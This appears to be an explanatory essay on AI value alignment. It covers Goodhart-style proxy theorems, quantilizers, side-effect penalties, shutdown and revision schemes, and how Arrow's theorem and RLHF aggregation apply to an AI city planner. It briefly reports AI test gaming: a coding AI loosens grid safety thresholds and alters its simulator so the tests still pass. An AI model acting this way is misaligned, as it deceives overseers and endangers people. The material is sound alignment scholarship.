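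Theorem 2 states when this can happen. It concerns the set of possible states worth at least u, {s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}. If this set is compact, which here means closed and bounded, then changing any attribute far enough in one direction either breaks the constraint C(s) ≤ 0 or brings the state's value below u. The theorem shows that the set is compact for every u if and only if the following holds: for any u, however low, any continuous increasing proxy that omits something, and any omitted attribute k, there is a number B such that if bₖ is below B, fully optimising the proxy brings true value down to u or lower.

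The proof resembles that of Theorem 1. Compactness guarantees that one of the states worth at least u gives the AI its highest score among them. If the floor is low enough, the AI can score higher by taking a little more from the omitted attribute and using it to increase something its goal includes. The resulting state scores higher than every state worth at least u, so an AI that keeps raising its score must eventually stay in states worth less than u. Without compactness, one can construct a proxy and a path on which the score rises as high as it can go while true value keeps returning to at least u.

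Compactness tends to hold when each extra unit of an attribute adds less value, relative to the resources it uses, the more of that attribute there already is. It fails in another of Neth's examples, where value is x + 2y, the limit is x + y ≤ 5 and the proxy is y. A point of y is always worth two points of x and uses the same amount of the limit as one point of x. Putting everything into y therefore gives people the most value, and leaving x out of the goal does no harm.

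Neth has two objections to compactness as an explanation of why proxies fail. First, the lower bound may not be low. In his first example, an AI that maximises x starting from (2, 2), worth 4, finishes at 4.25, so people are better off. In his words, "The lower bound rescues us." If the AI starts from (3, 3), worth 6, people end up worse off. Second, compactness rules out any value function with a limit on how bad things can get, but proxies can clearly fail under such functions too.

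He proposes a condition he calls Actual Balance, which requires that some omitted attribute is above its floor today and that every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. If the condition holds, then by Theorem 1 full optimisation must leave people worse off than they are now. Unlike compactness, this condition depends on where the floors are, and it can hold even if there is a limit on how bad things can get. It requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, without any measure of how much better one is than another.

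Actual Balance is stricter than it needs to be, however. In the four-attribute city, a state with no easy crossings can be worth 17.3 if each of the other three scores is about 5.8. That is more than the starting value of 16, so the condition fails for crossings, and by symmetry for quiet streets. The AI still leaves the city worse off, because it destroys both. It would be enough for the starting state to be worth more than every state in which all the omitted attributes are at their floors.

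In every version, the danger depends on how well things are already going. A badly run city might be at (1, 1, 3, 3), worth 8, with most of its resources wasted. The same AI with the same goal would raise that value to 14.1. Residents would lose their crossings and quiet streets but, by their own values, be much better off overall. So these results give the strongest reason against handing an AI an institution that already serves many values fairly well.

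Neth also measures how much value a city loses by pursuing a proxy. In the original city, the loss is 5.9 points (20 − 14.1) compared with the best possible state and 1.9 points compared with doing nothing. If the council could find out what residents really value and pursue that instead, it should be willing to give up as much as 5.9 points through surveys, meetings and delay to do so.

### Goals that mention everything but weigh it wrongly

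So far, the AI's goal has left out half of what people value. Neth points out that a real proxy might instead include every attribute in a simplified form. For example, if true value were a weighted sum and nobody knew the weights, officials might add up the scores without weighting them. A council that had heard from its pensioners would probably include crossings in the formula, even if it gave them the wrong weight.

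Suppose the city's formula counts crossings and quiet streets at half their true worth. The AI ends at about (6.3, 6.3, 3.2, 3.2), which is worth 19.0, well above the starting value of 16. Full optimisation would leave the city worse off than it started only if the council undercounted them by a factor of more than seven. An AI planner could therefore do good with a rather poor formula, provided nothing important was missing.

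Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, show that this reassurance has limits. They study proxies that rise with every attribute people value but may trade those attributes off at different rates than people would. The Pareto frontier is the set of states in which increasing any attribute requires reducing another. When the set of possible states is bounded, optimizing some such proxy brings true value down to η or lower if and only if some state on the frontier is worth η or less. A goal that includes everything people value can therefore still lead to the worst state on the frontier.

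Including an attribute in a goal does little good if its weight is tiny. The worst points on the city's frontier are states like (10, 0, 0, 0), with fast cars and nothing else. They are worth only 10, less than the 14.1 that came from leaving out two attributes entirely. Maximizing a formula that counts car speed in full and the other three attributes at a thousandth of their worth leads very close to this point, even though the formula includes all four. Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant AI whose goal includes both meals served and customer satisfaction, but which could end up sacrificing satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

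A proxy of this kind at least reaches the frontier, so it never wastes resources. It can drive people to the worst possible state only if the set of possibilities is unusual, and Cross and colleagues call such a set "not terribly natural".

They prove a separate result about goals that are right almost everywhere, and illustrate it with a railway junction. Two trains approach, and an AI sets two switches. The operators value the four settings as follows:

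| Setting | Operators' value | AI's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight on | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1.0 |

The AI agrees with the operators about three settings out of four. A test that allowed disagreement on a quarter of the settings would pass it, and it would then crash the trains. In general, if people consider no state perfect, a single wrongly valued state is enough to cause a catastrophe, because a strong optimiser will look for whichever state scores highest on its goal. A junction with 20 switches has more than a million settings, and an AI could be right about all but one of them and still choose a collision. When the states form a continuous range, some catastrophic proxy goal will pass the test however strict it is, because one can always add a spike in value too narrow for the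 test to find.

These are worst cases. Someone could write down the railway AI's values, but the theorem gives no reason to think that anyone would, or that training would produce them. Cross and colleagues accept this and say that the spike in their proof is not natural. To calculate the risk, a researcher would need to know how likely training is to produce each possible goal. Cross and colleagues suggest assuming that simpler goals are more likely, but then the answer depends heavily on how one measures simplicity.

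Railways also use interlocking equipment that prevents anyone from setting conflicting routes, even a controller that rates a crash highly. A city could likewise set a minimum crossing time that its AI had no power to shorten. Such limits protect against dangers that somebody has already thought of, but they don't protect tacit values.

### How much a safe goal would have to say

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) quantifies, in bits, how much information a goal must contain to be sufficient. The analysis covers goals that depend only on outcomes, and assumes that the designer fixes the goal before the AI learns how its world works.

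Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between two baselines. The higher baseline is the result of an AI that knows nothing about the world or about what people want. Such an AI can achieve little, but it also does little harm. Their example is an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. The lower baseline is the result of an extremely capable AI that pursues an arbitrary goal. This is much worse, because the AI has the skill to remake the world in a form nobody asked for.

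They then prove that a goal which keeps a fully capable AI above the threshold must contain at least this much information about what people value:

(1 / p) × D

Here p is the chance that a capable AI could bring about the most reachable outcome, averaged over the worlds it might find itself in. D is a standard measure of the distance between two probabilities, here the safety threshold and a figure slightly above what an arbitrary goal would achieve. D grows as good outcomes become rarer.

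The division by p accounts for the need for fallbacks. If the council's goal picked out one excellent future for the city, and that future turned out to be impossible, the AI would pursue whatever its goal ranked next. The goal therefore has to rank many good futures above the bad ones, enough that at least one will probably be achievable.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and an arbitrary goal would achieve about 0.001. Then D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, a safe goal needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, about as much text as a novel. If p is one in a trillion, it needs at least 500 gigabytes. So the theorem alone doesn't show that a safe goal is impossible to write. Marklund and colleagues argue that the real figures would be enormous, because they treat an outcome as a complete history of what happens. In their coding example, specifying one safe history might take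 terabytes, and the goal might need millions or billions of them.

The theorem's weak point is its assumption that learning the value of one outcome gives the AI no information about the value of any other. In the city, an AI that learned it was bad to trap pensioners at home on one street would have no idea whether it was bad on the next, whereas human values clearly carry over between such cases. Marklund and colleagues recognise this problem and extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes, where learning the value of one member reveals the value of them all. They argue that the required information would still be huge, assuming that all the outcomes in a group are about equally hard to reach. But a broad group, such as all the futures in which old people can get about, contains some outcomes that are easy to reach and others that are impossible. An AI could almost always reach some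 member of the group, which would make p large and the bound small. How much information a safe goal needs therefore depends on how far human values generalise, which the theorem cannot establish.

Marklund and colleagues' power grid example is persuasive even without their theorem. A utility company tells a coding AI to reduce outages and keep passing its simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the AI loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Outages fall, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. The company could forbid both changes once it knew about them. Marklund and colleagues agree that designers can usually fix any particular failure, but think there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

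### Stopping short of the maximum

These disasters all happen at or near the maximum, and an institution need not optimise that far. Marklund and colleagues prove a companion result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, for an AI that is rewarded for a higher score but penalised for moving away from a harmless baseline policy. However little information the goal is allowed to contain, there is some goal and some level of optimisation pressure at which the AI does better than the status quo, as long as some of the equally promising baseline policies turn out better than others. This doesn't mean that every goal is beneficial under light pressure, since some could make things worse from the first step.

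The city's AI was helpful until its score reached 10, but the council cannot tell this from the score because nothing special happens to it at 10. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the turning point in advance, because they would need the true value function in mathematical form, and anyone who had that would not need a proxy.

El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka studied the error in a proxy, meaning the gap between a plan's score and its true value. Imagine an AI that compares a million traffic-signal plans. If large errors are much rarer than large differences in real quality, the plan with the top score is probably a good one, and comparing more plans helps. But if a few plans have enormous errors, perhaps because a faulty sensor records their journeys as instant, the top score will probably belong to one of those. Comparing more plans then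 becomes useless, and in some cases harmful. The proofs cover particular families of probability distributions.

Maier and colleagues consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because errors can grow in any of the many directions that a goal leaves open. That is a reason for caution, but being unable to verify that a proxy is safe is not the same as having evidence that it is dangerous. People may also notice a turning point as they pass it, even if nobody can predict it.

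The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) introduced Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, a proposed way to limit optimisation without having to find the turning point. Her motivating example was an AI told to make money on the stock market, which would do so without regard to whether it caused a crash. A quantilizer starts from a range of ordinary plans, ranks them by score, keeps a top fraction q, and picks one of those at random.

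Suppose the city's engineers would normally consider 10,000 signal plans, and five of them would trap old people at home. An AI that takes the top-scoring plan may well choose one of the five, because short pedestrian phases score well. A quantilizer that keeps the top 1 per cent picks at random from 100 plans, so its chance of picking one of the five is at most 5 per cent. If it keeps the top 10 per cent, the chance is at most 0.5 per cent. In general, a quantilizer that keeps the top fraction q is at most 1/q times as likely to pick a bad plan as a random choice from all the plans would be. This limit holds even if nobody knows which plans are bad or why, so the method protects tacit values as well as stated ones.

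The protection weakens with repetition. If the city picked a new plan every week, a 5 per cent risk each time would mean a 93 per cent chance of at least one bad week in a year, and a 0.5 per cent risk would mean a 23 per cent chance. Keeping a larger fraction makes the AI safer but less useful, since it will more often choose a mediocre plan. The method also relies on the ordinary plans being mostly acceptable, so if the engineers' plans have always neglected pedestrians, a quantilizer's plans will too.

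### Revising the goal as results appear

Theorems 1 and 2 assume that the goal never changes, but a council can change its AI's goal whenever it likes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also model a person who watches the results and, at regular intervals, may replace the proxy or switch the machine off.

In the worst case this doesn't help at all. A machine could destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in its score before anyone reacted, so the only completely safe choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the machine is efficient, meaning that it doesn't waste the resources it takes. The person can then guarantee some improvement by choosing the attributes with the highest sensitivity for the goal. Sensitivity is how much value an attribute adds for the resources it uses.

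At the city's starting point, cars and buses each have a sensitivity of 0.5, while crossings and quiet streets each have 0.07, so the council was right to begin with cars and buses. When the city reaches (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are 0.1 and no further gain is possible. The AI must also change the city slowly enough for the council to keep up.

A stronger result holds for a machine that can keep every attribute outside its goal unchanged. The person names only two attributes at a time, the most and least sensitive, and lets the machine find the best balance between them. Repeating this leads to the best possible state. In the city example, it takes two steps. The AI balances cars against crossings, which brings both to 5, and then balances buses against quiet streets, which brings those to 5 as well.

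Neth objects that this is too demanding. To find the sensitivities, the council would have to measure every attribute and know how much each one matters, and if it could do that, it would hardly need a proxy. He suggests an easier approach, "chill optimization", in which the council needs only a general sense of whether life is getting better or worse. If life is getting worse, the council stops the AI and tries to write a better goal.

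The main danger is stopping the AI too late. Suppose the AI raises its two scores by half a point each month. Value peaks at 20 after eight months. If the council stops the AI three months after that, value is 18.6, still well above its starting level of 16. One month later it is back to 16. Because the decline speeds up, a council that waited for firm evidence might act just too late. Neth adds that things may also get worse for unrelated reasons, such as a recession, and that officials may have legal or institutional reasons to keep pursuing a failing target.

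### Letting the planner doubt its goal

An AI might also treat its stated goal as uncertain evidence of what people want. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite Eckersley, who argued in 2018 against rigid objectives and for an AI that is always somewhat uncertain about its objectives.

Suppose the city's AI thinks it equally likely that residents value crossings and quiet streets as much as cars and buses, or that they don't value them at all. If it maximises expected value, it gives crossings and quiet streets half weight. The result is worth 19.0 if residents do value them, compared with the 14.1 it reached when it was certain and wrong. Unlike an AI that is sure of its goal, it also has a reason to ask residents what they value. Knowing the answer would let it raise the value from 19.0 to 20 in the first case, and from 12.6 to 14.1 in the second, where only cars and buses count. That is an average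 gain of about 1.3 points, so it should ask whenever asking reduces value by less than that.

Marklund and colleagues also recommend an AI that keeps learning what people want. It can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, take feedback on what it has done, and pick up clues from its surroundings. Their information bound then no longer applies in its original form, because nobody has to put everything into the goal at the start.

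Uncertainty helps only with possibilities the AI has considered, though. The AI in this example already suspected that crossings might matter. If its designers gave it only formulas about cars and buses, it could be unsure how to balance the two, ask sensible questions about that, and still reduce the crossings to zero.

### Penalising side effects

In principle, penalizing an AI for side effects avoids the need to list every value in its goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the AI leaves every attribute its goal omits exactly as it was, any rise in its score is a real gain.

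Under a strict ban on side effects, the AI could improve nothing in the city, because crossings and quiet streets already use 98 of the 100 units of resources and cars and buses use the other 2. In the badly run city at (1, 1, 3, 3), the same ban works very well. Cars and buses can rise to 6.4 each while everything else stays as it was, for a value of 18.8, whereas the same AI reached only 14.1 without the ban. A ban on side effects therefore suits an institution that is wasting resources, but is of little use to one that faces hard choices about how to allocate them.

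A milder penalty would allow some trade, but someone has to decide how large it should be, which brings back the problem of weights. It is also hard to penalise changes to things nobody has listed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein to compare the world with how it would have been if the AI had never existed, and to penalise any large difference. This would cover the pensioner's walk without anyone mentioning it, but it would also penalise good changes. If the new signals led people who had been stuck indoors for years to go out again, the AI would lose points for that.

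## Mathematical results on combining conflicting values

The theorems on omitted attributes treat the city's residents as one person. Suppose instead that they disagree. The council has a grant that can pay for clinics, policing or parks, but only one of them, and tells its AI to choose whatever the residents want. They fall into three equal groups:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
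|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clinics | Policing | Parks |
| 2 | Policing | Parks | Clinics |
| 3 | Parks | Clinics | Policing |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer clinics to policing, groups 1 and 2 prefer policing to parks, and groups 2 and 3 prefer parks to clinics. Every option loses to another by two to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. Each resident's preferences are consistent, but an AI told to find the plan that a majority prefers to all others would find none. If it held votes in rounds, their order would determine the outcome. If the first vote is between clinics and policing, clinics win and then lose to parks. If the first vote is between policing and parks, policing wins and then loses to clinics.

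Dividing the grant doesn't necessarily help. If each group cared only about its favourite service, two groups could vote down an equal split and share the third group's money. The third group could then win one of them over by offering it a larger share.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other rule would do better. Earlier writers had studied voting methods one at a time. Arrow listed the conditions a good method should meet and looked for methods that met all of them. In the modern form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), the conditions are:

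- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule gives an answer whatever rankings people happen to have.
- *Social ordering*: the answer is a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone prefers clinics to parks, the rule ranks clinics above parks.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the rule's ranking of clinics against parks depends only on how each person ranks those two, and not on what anyone thinks of policing.
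- *Non-dictatorship*: there is nobody whose preferences the rule always follows, whatever everyone else wants.

Arrow proved that when there are three or more options and a finite number of people, no rule meets all five.

The standard proof uses Condorcet's cycle. A set of people is decisive if the city's ranking follows them whenever they all agree. By weak Pareto, the whole population is decisive. Suppose groups 1 and 2 are decisive together. Both prefer policing to parks, so the city ranks policing above parks. If it also ranks clinics above parks, group 1 has overruled everyone else, because nobody else prefers clinics to parks. If it doesn't, parks rank at least level with clinics, so policing, which ranks above parks, also ranks above clinics. Only group 2 prefers policing to clinics, so group 2 has overruled everyone else.

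Either way, a smaller group has beaten all the others on one pair of options. Independence means it will win again whenever people rank that pair as they did here, and a further argument extends this to every other pair, so the smaller group is also decisive. Dividing it repeatedly leaves a single decisive person, who is a dictator.

Arrow's theorem shows that every rule fails for some possible set of rankings, which may not be the rankings in a given city. The political scientist William Riker went well beyond this result when he concluded that democracy, understood as government by the will of the people, is an incoherent illusion. Duncan Black showed that majority voting produces no cycles when the options lie along a line, such as tax rates of 20, 25 and 30 per cent, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Morreau (2014) points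 out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that Condorcet's three rankings cannot be arranged along any such line. Only surveys can establish which of these patterns real disagreements resemble.

The theorem applies to councils and parliaments as well as machines, and it leaves many usable rules for anyone willing to give up one condition. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) describe the usual lesson as relaxing independence. But the remaining rules can produce different winners. In their example, 23 voters rank options A, B and C. The Borda count, which gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second, chooses C. Instant runoff, which removes the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, chooses A. Ranked pairs, which breaks a cycle by ignoring its narrowest majority,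 chooses B. A council that told its AI to follow the voters would therefore still have to choose a voting rule.

### Votes that people have reason to falsify

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that honest voting can't be guaranteed. If a rule picks a single winner from people's rankings without using chance, and at least three options could win, then someone can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their ranking, unless the rule makes one person a dictator.

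Conitzer and colleagues use ratings to illustrate the temptation to misreport. Three people score a chatbot's answer out of 10, and their honest scores are 3, 6 and 6, for an average of 5. The person who thinks it deserves a 3 can lower the average to 4 by reporting 0. If the system used the median, the result would be 6 whatever score she reported. The median removes the incentive to misreport here because ratings fall along a line, so it can't do the same for the choice between clinics, policing and parks, which have no such order.

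People can exploit a voting rule only if they have some idea of how it works and how others will vote, but Conitzer and colleagues doubt that anyone can rely on voters' ignorance. An AI that consulted residents every week would give them many chances to learn both.

### When rights conflict with unanimity

In 1970 Amartya Sen proved that even weak Pareto, which seems the safest of Arrow's conditions, can conflict with individual rights. His example has one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people. A prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let his neighbour read it. The neighbour's first choice is for the prude to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it.

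If each man may decide whether he reads the book, nobody reading it ranks above the prude reading it, and the neighbour reading it ranks above nobody reading it. But both men would rather the prude read it than the neighbour, so the ranking forms a cycle. Sen showed that no rule that works for all possible preferences can both respect every unanimous preference and give at least two people the final say over one private matter each.

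The cycle arises because each man has preferences about what the other reads. A planner could ignore such preferences, which seems right for novels, but somebody would have to decide which matters are private, and many cases are less clear. For example, a resident may object to his neighbour's wood stove because he dislikes the neighbour's habits or because the smoke aggravates his asthma.

### Choosing how to compare people

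Arrow's rules use only rankings. He excluded strength of feeling because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Sen later extended Arrow's framework to allow such comparisons, and they can remove the cycle. Suppose each group in the city scores the three services out of 10:

| | Clinics | Policing | Parks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
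| Group 3 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 16 | 14 | 15 |

Clinics win if a point is worth the same in every group. But everyone gave their favourite service a 10, so the scores can't show whether one group has more at stake than another. If a point from group 2 counts for one and a half, policing wins with 19, against 16 for clinics and 17.5 for parks. If a point from group 3 does instead, parks win with 20, against 19 for clinics and 14 for policing. Adding up scores avoids Arrow's result only because somebody has chosen how to weigh one group's gain against another's loss.

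Measuring everything in pounds doesn't remove the choice. A *social welfare function* is a formula that scores states of society from the wellbeing or preferences of their members. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, describe two well-known examples. A utilitarian function adds up everyone's wellbeing, which amounts to adding up incomes if a pound is worth the same to everybody. A Rawlsian function counts only the wellbeing of the worst-off person. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, discuss Nash welfare, a rule between these two that multiplies people's utilities.

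Suppose the city's AI has to choose between three tax plans. The table shows the yearly income, in thousands of pounds, of one typical person from each third of the population:

| Plan | Poor | Middle | Rich | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 10 | 30 | 80 | 120 | 24,000 | 10 |
| Mixed | 18 | 35 | 50 | 103 | 31,500 | 18 |
| Level | 22 | 25 | 30 | 77 | 16,500 | 22 |

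Growth ranks first under the sum, Mixed under the product and Level under the worst-off rule. All three rules satisfy unanimity and treat everyone alike, and the data are sound.

Part of the disagreement is about how much good money does. A utilitarian who thinks that doubling anyone's income does them the same amount of good, whether they start on £10,000 or £40,000, would maximise the product of incomes and choose Mixed. Economists often express the whole range with a single number, ε, by scoring each income x as

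x^(1 − ε) / (1 − ε)

and adding up the scores. Setting ε to 0 gives the plain sum. At 1 the formula becomes the logarithm of x, which ranks plans in the same order as the product. As ε grows, the poorest person counts for more and more. For these plans, the AI chooses Growth if ε is below about 0.7, Mixed if it is between about 0.7 and 3.8, and Level if it is higher. No quantity of tax records will tell the council which figure to use. What a language model would choose if the council left it to decide is a matter for experiments.

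### The voting rule inside a learned reward

Chatbot developers usually avoid writing a formula. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of responses and say which they prefer. Software fits a reward model, which gives each response a score that predicts those choices, and the developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses. A city could score policies the same way. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that the standard method applies an aggregation rule even if its developers never chose one, because given enough data it ranks options by their Borda count.

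Suppose 55 residents rank three plans A, B, C and the other 45 rank them B, C, A. A majority puts A first. The Borda scores are:

- A: 55 × 2 = 110
- B: 55 × 1 + 45 × 2 = 145
- C: 45 × 1 = 45

An AI trained on these residents' choices would therefore adopt plan B.

The reason is how the software fits the scores. It uses a model in which people choose A over B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is an option's score. In Halpern and colleagues' version of the proof, the best fit makes each option's predicted average win rate equal its real one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the order of the scores must match the order of the real win rates. The real win rates are 55 per cent for A, 72.5 per cent for B and 22.5 per cent for C, which are the Borda scores divided by 200.

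In this example, the best-fitting scores put B about 0.53 above A, so the model predicts that 63 per cent of residents would choose B over A. In reality, 55 per cent choose A. More data wouldn't correct this, because no single set of scores can reproduce all three of the real comparisons.

B may be the right answer, since nobody ranks it last, whereas 45 people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable options over divisive ones, which critics see as a bias towards blandness. But the council may never learn that its AI used this rule, or how easily the result could have been different.

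For example, C could be the same plan as B with one fewer patrol car. Without C, plan A beats B by 55 to 45. Adding C changes the winner, even though everyone thinks C is slightly worse than B. Conitzer and colleagues call this a failure of independence of clones, and expect it to matter for chatbots because many candidate responses are nearly identical. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to options that closely resemble many others, but someone has to define when two options count as similar.

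When preparing the data, developers often replace a split vote with a single label for the majority's preference, which can also change the rule. According to Halpern and colleagues, the model then ranks options by how many head-to-head majority contests they win, which would make A the winner. They also report that a reward model that scores options by a limited set of features, as any practical model must, can rank one response above another even when everyone prefers the second.

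The 55 residents also have a reason to lie. If 36 of them falsely reported the ranking A, C, B, plan B's score would fall to 109 and plan A would win with 110.

Comparisons also don't show how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well-off students. Most would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose 80 per cent of the students are well off and each loses one point from reading about the grant, while each of the others gains 20. Mentioning it would bring an average gain of 3.2 points per student, but four in five comparisons would favour leaving it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only comparisons can always recover the average benefit.

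Halpern and colleagues report how large the loss can be in terms of η, a measure of how reliably people choose the option that is better for them. When η is large, the best achievable total welfare is, in the worst case, at least about η times what the Borda-style method achieves. No rule that takes one comparison from each person can guarantee that this ratio stays below about η/2. Both bounds get worse as people choose more reliably, because when people always choose the option that is even slightly better for them, a resident who barely prefers a plan gives the same answer as one whose life depends on it.

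A lottery-based method achieves the better figure. It picks options at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other option or lottery beats it on average. In the clinics example, it gives each service a one-in-three chance. Random selection is reasonable for a chatbot that answers the same question thousands of times, but residents may be less willing to have a lottery decide whether they get a clinic.

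An experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues gives evidence that combining judgments in this way affects real systems. They used comparisons in which raters had judged half the responses for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness, and tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness data scored the harmful answer higher in 3.7 per cent of cases, but was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. A model trained on both sets scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1 per cent of cases. Another model learned a range of possible scores for each response. Judging responses by the low end of that range reduced the figure to 13.4 per cent and lowered accuracy on helpfulness by only two percentage points. The conflict was between two sets of instructions rather than two groups of citizens, so the experiment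 shows that averaging can hide a conflict, but not how badly it would serve a public.

### Whether the AI should combine preferences at all

Korinek and Balwit propose binding an AI only where society agrees. They distinguish *direct alignment*, in which an AI pursues its operator's goals, from *social alignment*, in which it also considers everyone else it affects. Since no complete social ranking exists, they use a partial one. If people agree that B is better than C but can't agree about A, the AI must never choose C when it could choose B, and its instructions don't cover the choice between A and B. Society may leave that choice to the operator or settle it through politics and law. Rights are one way to write down what people agree on.

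This would protect people from outcomes that nearly everybody rejects. It doesn't help with the three tax plans, because each change from one plan to another has at least one group against it. Korinek and Balwit suggest that near-universal agreement could be enough, which would cover more cases but could bring the cycles back. With ten options and ten groups whose rankings rotate as in the clinics example, every option loses to another by nine to one. Having the AI do nothing until people agree isn't neutral either, because it keeps the present tax system, which suits whoever benefits from it.

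Conitzer and colleagues would rather combine preferences openly. In one of their proposals, a jury ranks the possible responses to each prompt, and developers choose a known voting rule to merge the rankings into one before training the reward model. In another, software learns to predict how different kinds of people would rate a response, so that developers can combine the ratings of a simulated population that matches the people affected. They also consider building separate AIs for groups that disagree, but concede that this may not suit a national government whose system affects every citizen.

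Their approach wouldn't show which rule is right, but residents would at least know that the city had chosen plan B by the Borda count. They could argue for another method or ask who was on the jury.

A different response is to make the AI uncertain about what is better. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, thinks that Arrow's theorem may not bind AI systems, since they might be able to compare people's preferences directly. He is more concerned about a set of theorems in population ethics, which compares societies with different numbers of people. One of them shows that four plausible principles lead to a cycle:

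- Some equal population with very high wellbeing is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living.
- If two populations are the same size and the first is perfectly equal, the first is better if everyone in it is better off than everyone in the second.
- Adding people with good lives, while making everyone else better off, does not make things worse.
- For any well-off population, there is some larger number of badly-off people such that everyone having an equal, middling life would be at least as good as having the two groups side by side.

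These theorems matter for a planner whose decisions affect who is born or how long people live, as health policy does. Eckersley argues that learning the principles from people wouldn't help, because their judgments contain the same conflict. He recommends that the AI treat the conflict as uncertainty, and he calculates how much uncertainty it needs. If n principles form a cycle, any complete ranking must violate at least one of them. The chances of violating each principle therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one principle has a 1/n or greater chance of being violated. If someone insisted on all three majority verdicts about clinics, policing and parks, an AI could not get all three chances of violation below one in three.

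Eckersley suggests that an AI unsure which option is better could ask a person, choose at random or do nothing, though he admits that none of these is ideal. He also conjectures, without proof, that powerful AIs with uncertain goals would be less inclined to take power away from others.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) treats the problem as one of governance. LaCroix argues that an AI can fail people because its objective is wrong, because they can't see what it is doing, or because it serves some people at the expense of others. Predictive policing can involve all three. Software trained on biased arrest records repeats the bias, and the neighbourhoods it affects most have the least power to correct it. A better voting rule would do little for people who can't vote. LaCroix therefore asks whether a system is "aligned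 enough, for whom, and at what cost", and wants institutions that keep reopening the question. But those institutions will still have to make decisions, and Arrow's theorem also applies to any committee that votes on what the AI should do.

The most direct opposition to combining preferences comes from Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*. They argue roughly as follows:

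1. People say they want AI to be accurate, honest and competent.
2. When they rate its answers, they tend to reward agreement, confidence and flattery.
3. Even sincere and widely shared preferences can damage a society, as where people accept bribery as a normal way to get things done.
4. Therefore developers should train AI to meet fixed standards that don't depend on approval.

Their standard is competence, measured by results, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Differences in values may shape what the AI does only within those limits. Honesty is a limit rather than one goal among several because an AI that pursued only results might learn to tell people useful lies.

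For a public planner, this is most convincing on questions of fact. If most residents wrongly believe that burglary is rising, the AI should not plan as though it were. But an AI can't be competent at running a city until someone has decided which goals the city should pursue. Kazeev and Phan accept this, and treat the choice between contested goals as a legitimate trade-off that their standards leave open. The choice between Growth, Mixed and Level is such a trade-off. Lawfulness also depends on combining preferences, since legislatures make laws by voting.

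### Democracies without a formula

One reply to the argument from disagreement is that democracies already tax, spend and regulate without an agreed social welfare function. Governments use explicit formulas for some of these choices. Eckersley points out that the US Environmental Protection Agency puts a monetary value on a statistical life, based on what people will pay to avoid small risks. Britain's National Health Service values treatments by the quality-adjusted years of life they add. He thinks the impossibility results apply to these measures too. If so, their continued use suggests that institutions can use an imperfect formula for a long time, at least when it covers a limited range of decisions and people can depart from it.

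The reply is weaker for an AI that runs everything by one formula. Two councillors can vote for the same budget for opposite reasons without ever settling how much a poor person's pound is worth. The AI needs that figure in its formula before it can choose a plan, and it then applies the same figure every time. Suppose the three groups' scores for clinics, policing and parks stay the same for years, and the formula multiplies group 2's points by one and a half. The AI funds policing every year, and groups 1 and 3 never get their first choice. An elected council might fund clinics one year and parks another as alliances shifted, and losers have a reason to accept a result if they may win next time.

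Control of a council doesn't always rotate. A permanent minority of 45 per cent can lose every vote for decades, and the councillors who outvote it never have to publish the weight they give its interests. An AI's formula would at least put that weight in writing, where the minority could see it and challenge it in court. If the city let the formula expire with each annual budget, groups that can find allies would also have a regular chance to change it.

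## Surveys of what people want from public decisions

A council that has to set the weights in its AI's formula can ask residents what they should be. Researchers have collected such weights from thousands of people at a time, along with evidence of how much people disagree. The answers depend heavily on what the researchers thought to ask about.

### How much a short list leaves out

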